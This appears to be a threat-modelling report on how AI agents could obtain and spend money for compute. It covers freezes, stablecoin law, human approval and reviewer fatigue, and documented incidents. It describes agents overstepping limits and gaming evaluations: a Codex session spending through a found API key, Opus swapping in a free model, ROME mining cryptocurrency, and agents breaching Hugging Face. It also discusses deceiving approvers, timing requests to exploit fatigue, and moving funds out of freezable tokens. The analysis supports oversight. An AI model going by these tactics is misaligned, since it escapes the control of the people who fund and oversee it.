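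The November rule requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that its chips will give restricted companies remote access to more than a set amount of computing power, at one data centre or several linked ones. The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At $2 per GPU-hour, an agent with $100,000 could rent that many for less than three days. The limit is meant for companies that train or run AI on a large scale. An AI actor that needed one server would reach about 1% of it.

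The rule's customer checks could still affect a small buyer. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre's customers belong to the restricted group, and must treat a refusal to give enough information as a warning sign. A data centre may therefore start asking all its customers who owns them. An agent with a self-held wallet and no named owner could not answer truthfully. But if an American company's agent ordered machines on the company's account without anyone there knowing, the data centre could satisfy the rule by confirming that the company owned the account, without discovering what the agent had done.

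## Can an agent's money be traced, frozen or returned?

After an agent makes a bad payment, whether by mistake, because somebody tricked it, or for a purpose of its own, the victim will want the money back. Investigators may care more about freezing what the agent has left, so that it can't buy more compute. How likely either is to succeed depends on the kind of money.

| | Who can reverse a payment | Who can freeze the balance | How fast | On what basis |
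|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card | The card company, through a dispute with the merchant | The card company; the cardholder, by blocking the card | Minutes to block a card; often weeks to settle a dispute | Consumer credit law and card network rules |
| Bank transfer | The banks, if the money is still in the recipient's account | The bank that holds the account | Hours or days, with less chance of success as time passes | Payment law, bank rules and court orders |
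| Stablecoin | Nobody; some issuers can destroy the tokens and issue replacements | The issuer, at any address | Minutes once the issuer decides to act; days or longer to identify the address | The issuer's terms, sanctions and court orders |
| Bitcoin, ether and other coins with no issuer | In practice, nobody | An exchange, for coins it holds; nobody, for coins in a self-held wallet | Immediately, if the coins are at an exchange that agrees to act | Orders against the exchange or the person with the key |

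Reversing a payment returns the money but doesn't undo the purchase. If an agent rents a server for a week and the agent's owner disputes the charge a month later, the hosting company may lose the money, but the agent has already used the server. A freeze prevents the agent from renewing its compute, but the agent can still use what it has prepaid.

Blockchain payments can be reversed only in rare cases. Marino and Juels acknowledge that Ethereum's users rolled back its ledger at least once. But that required broad agreement among the people who run the network, which the victim of an ordinary theft has little hope of getting.

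### How an issuer blocks an address

A stablecoin is a smart contract that records how many tokens each address holds. The contract also has a deny list, which only the issuer can change. If the issuer adds an agent's address to the list, the contract rejects any transfer from that address. The agent can still sign payments with its private key, but they will fail, including payments made through x402.

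When a stablecoin issuer freezes an address, it blocks only its own tokens there. The agent can still spend any ether at that address. If the agent swapped its stablecoins for Bitcoin before the freeze, the issuer can block only the tokens' new owner, who may have bought them honestly.

Before an issuer can act, someone has to find the right address. Investigators can follow money on a public ledger from one address to the next until it reaches a company that knows who its customer is, such as an exchange. They can also trace it back to whoever first funded the agent. Marino and Juels accept that this openness can expose users, and that some exchanges give governments customer information. To have an address's tokens frozen, investigators need evidence that the money is connected to a crime or a sanctioned party. They don't need to establish that an AI controls the address, which is hard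 to do from blockchain records.

Even when a theft is large and public, freezing may recover little. Rekt, a site that covers cryptocurrency thefts, reports that an attacker took $387.5 million from the exchange Bitget and that freezes "barely dented the loss". Some of the stolen money may have been in coins that nobody can freeze, so the case doesn't measure how well stablecoin issuers perform. But the victim was a large company with strong reason to raise the alarm, and an agent that quietly collected a few thousand dollars would attract much less attention.

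### Lobstar Wilde

On 20 February 2026, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet with $50,000 of SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. He told it to turn this into $1 million. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* describes how strangers then created a memecoin called LOBSTAR and gave the agent 5% of the supply. The agent also received fees when people traded the token, and it began giving small amounts of it to users on X.

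One user wrote that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL for treatment. The agent decided to send the user a small gift but sent its entire holding of LOBSTAR, about 53 million tokens. The user sold them within about 15 minutes.

Reports differ on the size of both the intended gift and the loss. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, quotes the agent's post, which gives another pair of figures.

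| | Intended gift | Value of the tokens sent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's post, quoted by ForkLog | $4 | "A quarter million dollars" |
| ForkLog | No separate figure | About $250,000 at the transfer; $440,000 later |
| SolanaFloor | $300 to $320 | About $441,000 at the transfer; almost $550,000 later |
| Marino and Juels | $100 | $450,000 |

The agent probably confused 4 SOL with $4, since SolanaFloor's estimate of the gift matches the price of the 4 SOL the man had requested. Marino and Juels's figure of $100 is harder to explain. Estimates of the loss differ mostly because the tokens' price was rising fast. All the sources agree on roughly how many tokens the agent sent, but SolanaFloor values them at $441,000 at the time of the transfer, while ForkLog gives nearly the same figure for a later time.

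The recipient got about $40,000 rather than any of these values, because his own sale pushed the price down. For a threat model, $40,000 is the most useful figure, since it is what the tokens could have bought that day.

Pash blamed a memory failure. The agent's program had crashed, and when he restarted it, the agent still had its notes and personality but no longer knew it owned a large stock of LOBSTAR. It bought a few tokens for the gift, checked its balance, saw 52 million and assumed it had just bought them all. An X user suggested that the agent had instead misread a number from its software and sent 52.4 million tokens rather than 52,439. Pash had access to the agent's files, so his explanation is better supported. A wallet that capped each gift at $500 would have prevented the loss in either case.

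Neither SolanaFloor nor ForkLog reports that the recipient returned anything. The value of the agent's wallet rose above $300,000 by the end of the weekend, but from trading fees and renewed interest in the token, not from recovering the gift. A freeze would have had to come within 15 minutes. After that, it would have affected the people who had bought the tokens from the recipient.

### AIxbt

AIxbt, an agent that comments on cryptocurrency markets, lost about 55 ether on 18 March 2025. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) puts the loss at roughly $100,000, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* gives 55.5 ether and $106,200, a difference mainly due to rounding.

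AIxbt's own account gave a third figure. According to Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K*, it posted that it "got baited into sending 55.5 ETH", but also claimed a total loss of only 30 ether. The agent's maintainer, who posts as rxbt, confirmed the larger loss.

The maintainer also rejected the agent's explanation, saying that a hacker had broken into a private dashboard the team used to control the agent and queued two malicious replies, which caused the transfer, rather than tricking the AI. The maintainer could see the team's systems, so this account is probably closer to the truth, though a developer has an interest in denying that its agent is easy to fool. If the account is right, better training would not have prevented the loss, because the order came through a channel the agent was supposed to obey.

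The team paused the dashboard and moved its keys, which protected the remaining funds. None of these reports describes any recovery of the stolen ether. Ether has no issuer that the team could have asked to block the thief's address. An exchange could have frozen the ether if the thief had deposited it there and the exchange had recognised it in time.

Pash restarted Lobstar Wilde, and AIxbt's team could change its keys, but being able to interfere with the agents did not give them control over money that had already gone to someone else.

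### Stablecoin rules in the United States

The GENIUS Act, which became law in July 2025, regulates companies that issue stablecoins for payment. Issuers must be able to freeze tokens involved in illicit activity, even if the holder was never their customer and keeps the tokens in a self-held wallet, according to Mondaq's *The GENIUS Act And Financial Crimes Compliance*. Because the duty concerns the tokens, it applies whether a person or an AI system signs the payments.

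The details depend on rules from several agencies. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a banking regulator, issued its final GENIUS Act rule on 21 October 2026. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Final GENIUS Act Rule* notes that this rule leaves money laundering and sanctions to a separate set of rules. Those separate rules were still proposals in early November, according to Mayer Brown's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rulemaking* (2026), although the Act takes effect on 18 January 2027.

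The proposed rules come from FinCEN and OFAC, the Treasury office that administers sanctions. They distinguish the primary market, where an issuer sells tokens to its customers or redeems them, from the secondary market, where other parties transfer them to each other. An agent that earns USDC from strangers and spends it on servers may operate entirely in the secondary market.

| Duty of the issuer under the proposal | Its own customers | Everyone else |
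|---|---|---|
| Check who they are | Yes | No |
| Report suspicious transactions | Yes | No |
| Block or freeze tokens when the law requires it | Yes | Yes |

The law firm Sidley says stablecoin issuers would not have to monitor the secondary market under the proposed rule. But they would have to obey a lawful order, such as a seizure warrant, to freeze, seize or "burn" (destroy) tokens, according to Orrick's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose Rule for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026). Mondaq's *Treasury Announces Proposed Rule to Implement the GENIUS Act's Requirements* adds that this would apply only to tokens or wallets that can be identified with "reasonable particularity". A court could order Circle to freeze a specific address, but an order to freeze the money of every misbehaving AI agent would not identify which tokens or wallets to freeze.

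An agent could avoid the GENIUS Act by using a stablecoin from an issuer that doesn't comply with it. That should become harder from 18 July 2028, when exchanges and similar businesses must stop dealing in non-compliant stablecoins, according to Legal 500's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rules For Stablecoin Issuers* (2026). The agent would then need a seller who accepted the token directly, or an exchange beyond the reach of US law.

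### Payment rules in the European Union

The European Union regulates both stablecoin issuers and the companies that hold and transfer stablecoins for customers. Its cryptocurrency law, MiCA, calls a stablecoin tied to a single official currency an e-money token. Firms that transfer these tokens may also need authorisation under PSD2, the EU's payments directive, as ordinary payment companies do.

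Regulators gave cryptocurrency firms until 2 March 2026 to adjust. By February, more than 100 had approached national authorities or applied for authorisation, according to the *Opinion on the end of the transition period* (2026) from the European Banking Authority (EBA). Firms that had not applied, or whose applications had failed, were supposed to stop holding and transferring e-money tokens for customers, according to PayTechLaw's *The Transition Period of EBA’s No Action Letters on PSD2 and MiCAR*. The EBA also counts a transfer between two wallets of the same customer as a payment service.

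A European business that wants a company-run wallet for its agent must therefore use an authorised firm, which has to verify the business's identity. These rules affect an agent with a self-held wallet only when it deals with a regulated company, for example to exchange tokens for euros.

For bank and card payments, European and British rules generally require strong customer authentication, which means the customer must prove their identity in two independent ways, such as a password and a fingerprint. The customer must also know the amount and the payee. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* asks how this can work if an agent chooses the purchase later. The customer might authenticate once when setting up the agent, or put a few merchants on a trusted list, but either method would have to satisfy the purpose of the rule as well as its wording. Osborne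 Clarke, a law firm, considers payments by agents permissible under existing EU law and thinks regulators may eventually issue specific requirements for them.

### Who pays for an agent's mistake

In the United States, customers may have less protection from their own agents than from thieves. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* sets out three bodies of law:

- **Transfers from a consumer's bank account.** If the customer gave the agent her login or card details, the law presumes that she authorised its payments, even those she didn't intend.
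- **Credit cards.** A payment counts as authorised if the agent appeared to have authority to make it. The customer can still dispute goods that never arrived or that she didn't accept, and in practice the merchant then bears the loss.
- **Wire transfers and business payments.** If the bank and its customer agreed on a reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer.

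The CBA, an association of US banks, similarly warns that consumers may be liable for their agents' mistakes and that agents may start using new payment systems with fewer protections. Stablecoins could be one example. In its October rule, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency declined to decide which consumer protection laws apply to stablecoin issuers, according to Legal 500's *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing The GENIUS Act* (2026).

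Mondaq considers the law on liability between customers and banks clear enough. Six large banks, however, including Bank of America and ING, complained of "unclear and inefficient allocation of liability" in principles they published in September 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026). The two positions are compatible because the banks were describing liability among everyone involved in a purchase. Mondaq agrees that the law doesn't settle how liability is divided between a customer and her agent's provider when the agent exceeds its instructions. Visa now requires these providers to register and to keep records of what the customer authorised.

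Under a forthcoming EU payments regulation, a payment that a fraudster initiates or alters will count as unauthorised, and the payment company will be liable for it, according to Linklaters' *PSD3 breakthrough*. The final texts were awaiting approval in April 2026, according to PwC Legal's *The PSR and PSD3 move forward* (2026). If AIxbt had used a European bank account, the hacker's two commands might have met this description. Lobstar Wilde's gift would not, because the agent made the payment by mistake. It is less clear whether the rule would apply if a false product description persuaded an agent to overpay, because the fraudster would have influenced the payment without initiating it.

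Britain's competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators issued a joint statement on AI agents in 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that the regulators expect businesses to remain responsible for their agents under existing consumer law. They also asked businesses to consider who would answer for a mistake and how a customer could put it right.

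All these rules assume that somebody can find the customer or the company. Wu (2026), in *Where AI meets blockchain*, agrees that existing regulation can hold a company responsible for an agent it deploys. The unresolved case is an agent that an anonymous developer has released on decentralised machines, because a victim might have a good legal claim but nobody to sue.

### How far freezing limits an AI actor

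Exchanges and stablecoin issuers can both freeze an agent's money, but under the American proposal an issuer wouldn't have to act until someone had identified the address. Exchanges have to monitor their own customers more closely, but that doesn't help with an agent that never uses an exchange.

A freeze works best against a large balance that stays in one place. Suppose an agent has $10,000 in USDC and spends $168 a week on compute. If Circle blocks its address after a week, the agent loses the remaining $9,832 and stops when its prepaid compute runs out. If the agent has already swapped $9,000 for Bitcoin, it loses only $832. To buy more compute, it can look for a seller who takes Bitcoin or buy stablecoins at a new address.

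Models might choose such an arrangement even if they weren't trying to avoid a freeze. Wu describes an experiment in which the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank that promotes Bitcoin, asked 36 models to make open-ended decisions about money in 9,000 scenarios. They chose stablecoins for payments 53% of the time and Bitcoin for long-term savings 79% of the time. The scenarios were hypothetical, so they don't show what an agent would do with its own funds. But an agent that followed this pattern would keep most of its wealth in Bitcoin, which has no issuer that could freeze it.

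An owner can avoid relying on a freeze by building a delay or a second approval into the wallet. Marino and Juels suggest wallets that need a human signature as well as the agent's, and transactions that can be reversed for a time. Either might have saved the money that Lobstar Wilde and AIxbt lost. Neither safeguard protects against an agent that already has money at an address it controls alone, because the agent would have no reason to move the money into a wallet with such limits.

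## How much does needing a human to pay hold an AI system back?

A wallet that needs a human signature is a good safeguard only if the person who signs can tell which payments to refuse. Even then, an AI actor could take compute without paying for it, or find someone who wants it to succeed. To see how much the need for a human payer slows it down, suppose an AI actor tries each of the three payment arrangements with the same model, tools and plan.

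### The same purchases under three arrangements

The AI actor needs 500 pieces of data at ten cents each and one server at $2,000 a month, so its first month costs $2,050. Assume that a person takes 30 seconds to read and approve a payment and that software takes two seconds to make one.

| | Human-paid | Delegated payment | Self-held wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions a person makes | 501 | One, when setting the limits | None, once the wallet has money in it |
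| Time to make the 500 small purchases | Over four hours, plus any wait for the person | About 17 minutes | About 17 minutes |
| Who can refuse a payment | The person, every time; the card company; the seller | The card company; the seller; the person, through the limits | The seller; the issuer, if the money is a stablecoin |
| Name on record | The payer's | That of whoever gave permission | Possibly none |
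| If the sponsor withdraws | Purchases stop, and the sponsor can cancel the server | The same | The agent keeps paying until its money runs out |

A person needs 250 minutes to approve the 500 small purchases. At $20 an hour, that time is worth $83, more than the $50 the data costs. The server accounts for 98% of the spending but takes only 30 seconds to approve. Human approval is therefore a heavy burden on small purchases but barely delays buying the server, which an AI actor needs most.

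Even the small purchases may not take long to approve. If all the data comes from one seller, the sponsor can buy $50 of credit in a single payment, so the whole month takes two approvals. This doesn't work if the agent buys from hundreds of sellers, but 500 approvals over a month come to about 17 a day, or eight minutes of work, which a sponsor might accept. Waiting for approval could be a bigger problem. If the agent asks for a server at midnight and its sponsor wakes at seven, it loses seven hours, which could ruin an attack that depends on speed.

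An AI agent that is allowed to spend its owner's money can pay as fast as one with its own wallet, and the owner can still stop the payments. However, a spending limit high enough to cover a server for the owner's work also lets the agent rent machines for its own purposes.

When an AI system pays without a person, nobody else checks whether a seller is cheating it. In *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.2 each passed 79 of 80 payment tasks. On 26 adversarial tasks, Astra passed all 26, but another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, passed only two. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was asked nine times to pay again for data it had already bought, and paid every time. Most successful scams were repeat charges or charges above the seller's listed prices. Ordinary software that compares receipts and prices could catch these, so even a weak model could avoid many of the losses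 without a person's help.

### How carefully people check

Most people say they want to approve purchases themselves. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) cites a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would let an agent do routine shopping tasks, but only about one in ten would let it complete a purchase by itself. Experiments with coding agents, which ask permission before they run commands, suggest that people who insist on approving everything may not look closely at what they approve.

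Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid participants. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 participants (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it came early in a session, and about 5% refused when it came after 50 or more other requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

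Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with that automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The participants also had nothing of their own at stake, and people might be more careful with their own money. But they knew somebody was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic also reports that its real users approve 97% of requests, but this is weaker evidence of carelessness because most of those requests were probably safe.

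In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with an agent, and recorded where they looked and what they did. The agent sometimes produced correct code, sometimes made a mistake that caused a visible failure, and sometimes made a silent mistake that passed the available checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent mistakes while feeling confident in their judgement. Some ran only general checks that couldn't have revealed the problem, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. A harmful purchase at an ordinary price from a well-known cloud company would resemble a silent mistake, because the payment would go through normally.

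A payment request is easier to understand than many computer commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in human review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request didn't give the user enough information to make an informed decision. For example, it showed a command but not how the command would affect the files. A payment request usually shows the seller and the price, but it can leave out what matters most, what the agent will do with the server.

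Some evidence suggests that people check an agent's purchases more closely than its other actions. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants supervised an agent on websites with manipulative designs. They tended to follow the agent's chosen path and overlook the manipulation, but they almost always examined its actions when it explicitly asked for confirmation, such as before placing an order. They usually then confirmed, so the study doesn't show how often they would have refused a bad purchase.

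Anthropic's figures allow a rough calculation of how much protection such a check provides, if we assume that a person refuses each harmful request with the same probability, independently of the others.

| Harmful requests the agent needs to make | Chance of at least one refusal, at 13.6% each | Chance of at least one refusal, at 5% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 5% |
| 5 | 52% | 23% |
| 12 | 83% | 46% |

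An AI actor that needs a person to approve one harmful purchase would usually get it. If it rented a server and needed a new approval every month for a year, it would probably be refused at some point, provided the reviewer stayed alert. This may overstate the chance of a refusal, because somebody who approved the server in January is likely to approve it again in February. Many cloud companies also charge a stored card automatically, so the person would only decide once.

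The agent may also be able to choose when to ask. If it makes its 500 small purchases first, the reviewer is already tired when the request for the server arrives. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both consider approval fatigue a core weakness of human oversight. It also cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out.

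Asking a person for approval less often may make the check stronger. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual requests. Many of those rejections are probably about the plan's quality, not its safety, but they show that people are reading the plans. An owner might examine one purchasing plan, with a purpose, a list of sellers and a limit of $2,050, more carefully than 501 separate payments. If so, letting the AI system pay within well-chosen limits would be safer than having a person nominally approve every payment.

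Another approach is for an agent to ask for approval only on purchases its user would want to review. Shimizu and colleagues collected 1,110 answers from 15 people on whether an agent should buy an item automatically, ask first or not buy it. The 16 models they tested often bought when people would have wanted them to stop, even when the models had flagged that important product information was missing. A simple program learned to predict a person's limits fairly well from 30 to 40 of that person's answers, though what it learned about clothes didn't carry over to hotels.

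A wallet that learns from a person's approvals needs the person to have thought about them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to finish rather than trust. If they do, the wallet would treat careless approvals as real permission.

Experienced users approve fewer of an agent's individual steps than beginners do but interrupt more often during complex tasks, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. An owner who interrupts an agent an hour after it rents a server can still stop most of what it would have done that month. Interrupting is much less useful after an irreversible cryptocurrency payment or a brief attack.

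### People who are deceived and people who agree

A careful reviewer may still approve a harmful purchase if the agent lies about its purpose. GPT-4 deceived a TaskRabbit worker in 2023, and models have since become much more persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), an AI system and professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm each tried to get people to donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. People gave about 15 pence more when they talked to the AI system.

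The charity was real and the sums were tiny, so the experiment doesn't show how easily an AI system could trick somebody into paying for a server. Even if everyone gave the whole pound, it would take more than a thousand donors to cover one month's rent. It would be more practical to deceive a single employee with a budget. An agent could describe the server as part of a project the company had already approved, and the employee might have no reason to doubt it.

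The agent would then have to keep the story consistent if the employee asked for results, a manager reviewed the bill, or the project ended. Current models may not do this well. In tests of whether agents could evade monitoring, models sometimes gave incoherent justifications, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a summary of work by the evaluation group METR.

An agent with a willing sponsor doesn't need to lie to get money. The sponsor might share its goal, hope to profit from it or be curious. Roland Bewick, for example, funded his agent's attempt to copy itself. A willing sponsor would approve every request, and could skip the approvals by giving the agent a card.

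The sponsor's name would still appear on the account, which might deter a sponsor who expected a police investigation. But the sponsor could avoid this by paying with cryptocurrency and keeping the key, since the seller would see the same anonymous payment whether the sponsor or the agent signed it. So for an agent with a willing sponsor, the main advantage of holding its own key is that it can keep operating if it loses that sponsor.

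Suppose an agent costs $2,050 a month to run and its sponsor is arrested after three months. If the sponsor was paying month by month, the agent can't renew its server. If the sponsor instead put $24,600 into the agent's own wallet at the start, the agent has enough left for another nine months, provided nobody freezes the money or shuts down the server.

### Using compute that somebody else pays for

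An AI system that can't get approval to buy compute may be able to use someone else's. In July 2026, a developer gave a large batch of work to ten sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, under a subscription with a usage limit. The developer's account, *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, describes how one session reached the limit and wrote programs to continue the work through OpenAI's pay-per-use service, using an access key from a file in its working folder. Its instructions were to keep going until it finished, and they didn't mention the pay-per-use service.

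In one day, these programs made 1,917 requests that cost about $453, and OpenAI automatically charged the developer's card three times. The developer had set a monthly limit of $600, but the July bill was $812.47. The agent's log didn't show these requests because separate programs had made them. The developer found them on the billing page. This is one person's account, though it includes figures from billing records.

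A person paid for the extra spending, but nobody approved it. The stored key had in effect given the agent a payment card with no working limit. At $453 a day, the agent would have spent the $2,050 from the earlier example in less than five days.

Claude Opus 4.6 found free compute when it faced a similar shortage. According to 80,000 Hours, METR had told it to use an older OpenAI model, but the account it was meant to use had no credit left. Opus searched the internet for a free AI model and used that instead, reasoning that the scorer would check only its output.

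Since early 2026, METR has collected cases of AI agents knowingly acting against their users' intentions. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44, of which 25 involved both overreach and deception. The cases come from public documents, AI companies' reports and METR's own tests. They are a selection of those that people noticed and chose to report, so they don't show how often agents behave this way. No agent in these cases disabled monitoring effectively or erased the evidence from its logs.

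METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises its wider study of agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. According to 80,000 Hours, an agent could obtain roughly as much compute as the employee using it. But METR found that agents couldn't hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation or protect one from a determined effort to shut it down.

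According to METR, agents that exceeded their authority were mostly trying to finish a task. They often did so when the task was hard, and some acquired or used resources they weren't meant to have. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took extreme action to gain long-term power. But Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which some agents exceeded their instructions even though they could have completed the task as intended. The Institute had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, and some of its instructions contained errors, so the agents might behave better in ordinary use.

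### Mining by an agent in training

The ROME case shows that an agent can also use somebody else's compute to try to make money. According to *Let It Flow* (2025), an Alibaba team's technical report on ROME, the team was training the agent with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens the behaviour that earns rewards. The agent could run code in what the team believed was a closed environment.

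A firewall at Alibaba's cloud business flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach the company's internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn coins by doing calculations for a blockchain. The team first suspected a faulty network setting or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs.

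The team compared the times of the alerts with its training records and found that the alerts matched episodes in which the agent was running code. In the logs, the team saw that the agent itself had taken the steps that caused the traffic. It had used some of the graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency and had opened a connection to an outside computer that could have allowed remote access. It had not been asked to do either, and its tasks did not require it.

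*Let It Flow* describes the mining in only a few sentences. It doesn't state how long the mining lasted, which coin the agent mined, whether it earned anything or whose address would have received any earnings. If the agent copied an address from an online example, any money went to a stranger. The paper also doesn't specify which version of the model was responsible or quote its reasoning, so outsiders can't tell whether the agent was trying to get money. The paper calls the behaviour a side effect of training.

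The mining case is good evidence that an agent can divert compute without being told to, but weak evidence that it was seeking wealth. A rule requiring human approval for payments wouldn't have prevented the mining, because the agent didn't pay for anything. The firewall detected the mining from its network traffic. An agent that used the same processors to run a copy of itself might have been harder to notice, because those machines were meant for running models.

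### The Hugging Face incident and a stolen key

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI systems to read the records, which were missing a small part of the activity.

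The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* calls the incident a clear case of unauthorised resource acquisition, though the agents acquired access to computer systems rather than money. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* reports that they also shared login credentials with one another. OpenAI was already paying for their compute, and no legitimate seller would have sold them access to Hugging Face's systems, so they could do serious harm without buying anything. But they depended on OpenAI's machines, and their activity wound down after many of the test runs ended on 12 July.

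A theft by human attackers shows how much compute one stolen key can provide. METR (2026) disclosed that somebody had used one of its keys for three weeks to make about $600,000 worth of model calls, using access that the model's developer gave METR for free. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* makes clear that the attackers were not METR's AI agents. The same sum would have covered the AI actor's budget of $2,050 a month for 24 years.

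An AI actor with comparable skills would have little need for a wallet in the short term. But stolen access usually lasts only until the victim notices and cancels the key, which a large bill may eventually force them to do. Paying for a server leaves no victim to complain, so the ability to pay is most useful to an AI actor that needs the same machines for months and wants to avoid attention.

### Which AI actors gain most from their own money

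An AI system gains little from direct access to money as long as a human sponsor is willing to pay. The sponsor can pay for a server in 30 seconds and use a card with preset limits for everything else. A wallet that the system controls itself becomes important if the sponsor is likely to be arrested, lose patience or disagree with the system about its goal.

An AI agent working covertly inside a company also gains little at first from being able to pay for compute itself. The company already pays for its compute, and the agent may have access to much more through the employee who uses it. Buying an outside server could make detection more likely, because the company could investigate the payment and the network traffic. According to 80,000 Hours, David Rein, who played a hostile model inside Anthropic for METR, estimated that an agent doing anything substantial would be caught within days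 or at most weeks. If the agent managed to leave the company's systems before then, it would lose the compute the company had been paying for and need another source.

Direct access to money matters most to an AI actor with no human ally and no reliable way to take compute. With $10,000 in a self-held wallet, it could pay for four months of the server and data in the earlier example. Without the wallet, it would have to find a sponsor, deceive someone or break into a computer before it could run. The money would also give it time to try those options, so a modest balance could matter even if the AI never earned any more.

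The agent would probably need that time. In one METR test, Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as possible, and it made nothing in any of its four runs. Four days is a short time to start a business, but an agent that did no better over four months would lose its server when the $10,000 ran out.

An agent could come to operate without a human sponsor even if it never escaped or stole anything. Its owner might put money in a wallet that only the agent controlled, let it rent its own server, and then die or lose interest. The agent could then keep paying its rent without having to persuade anyone to fund it.
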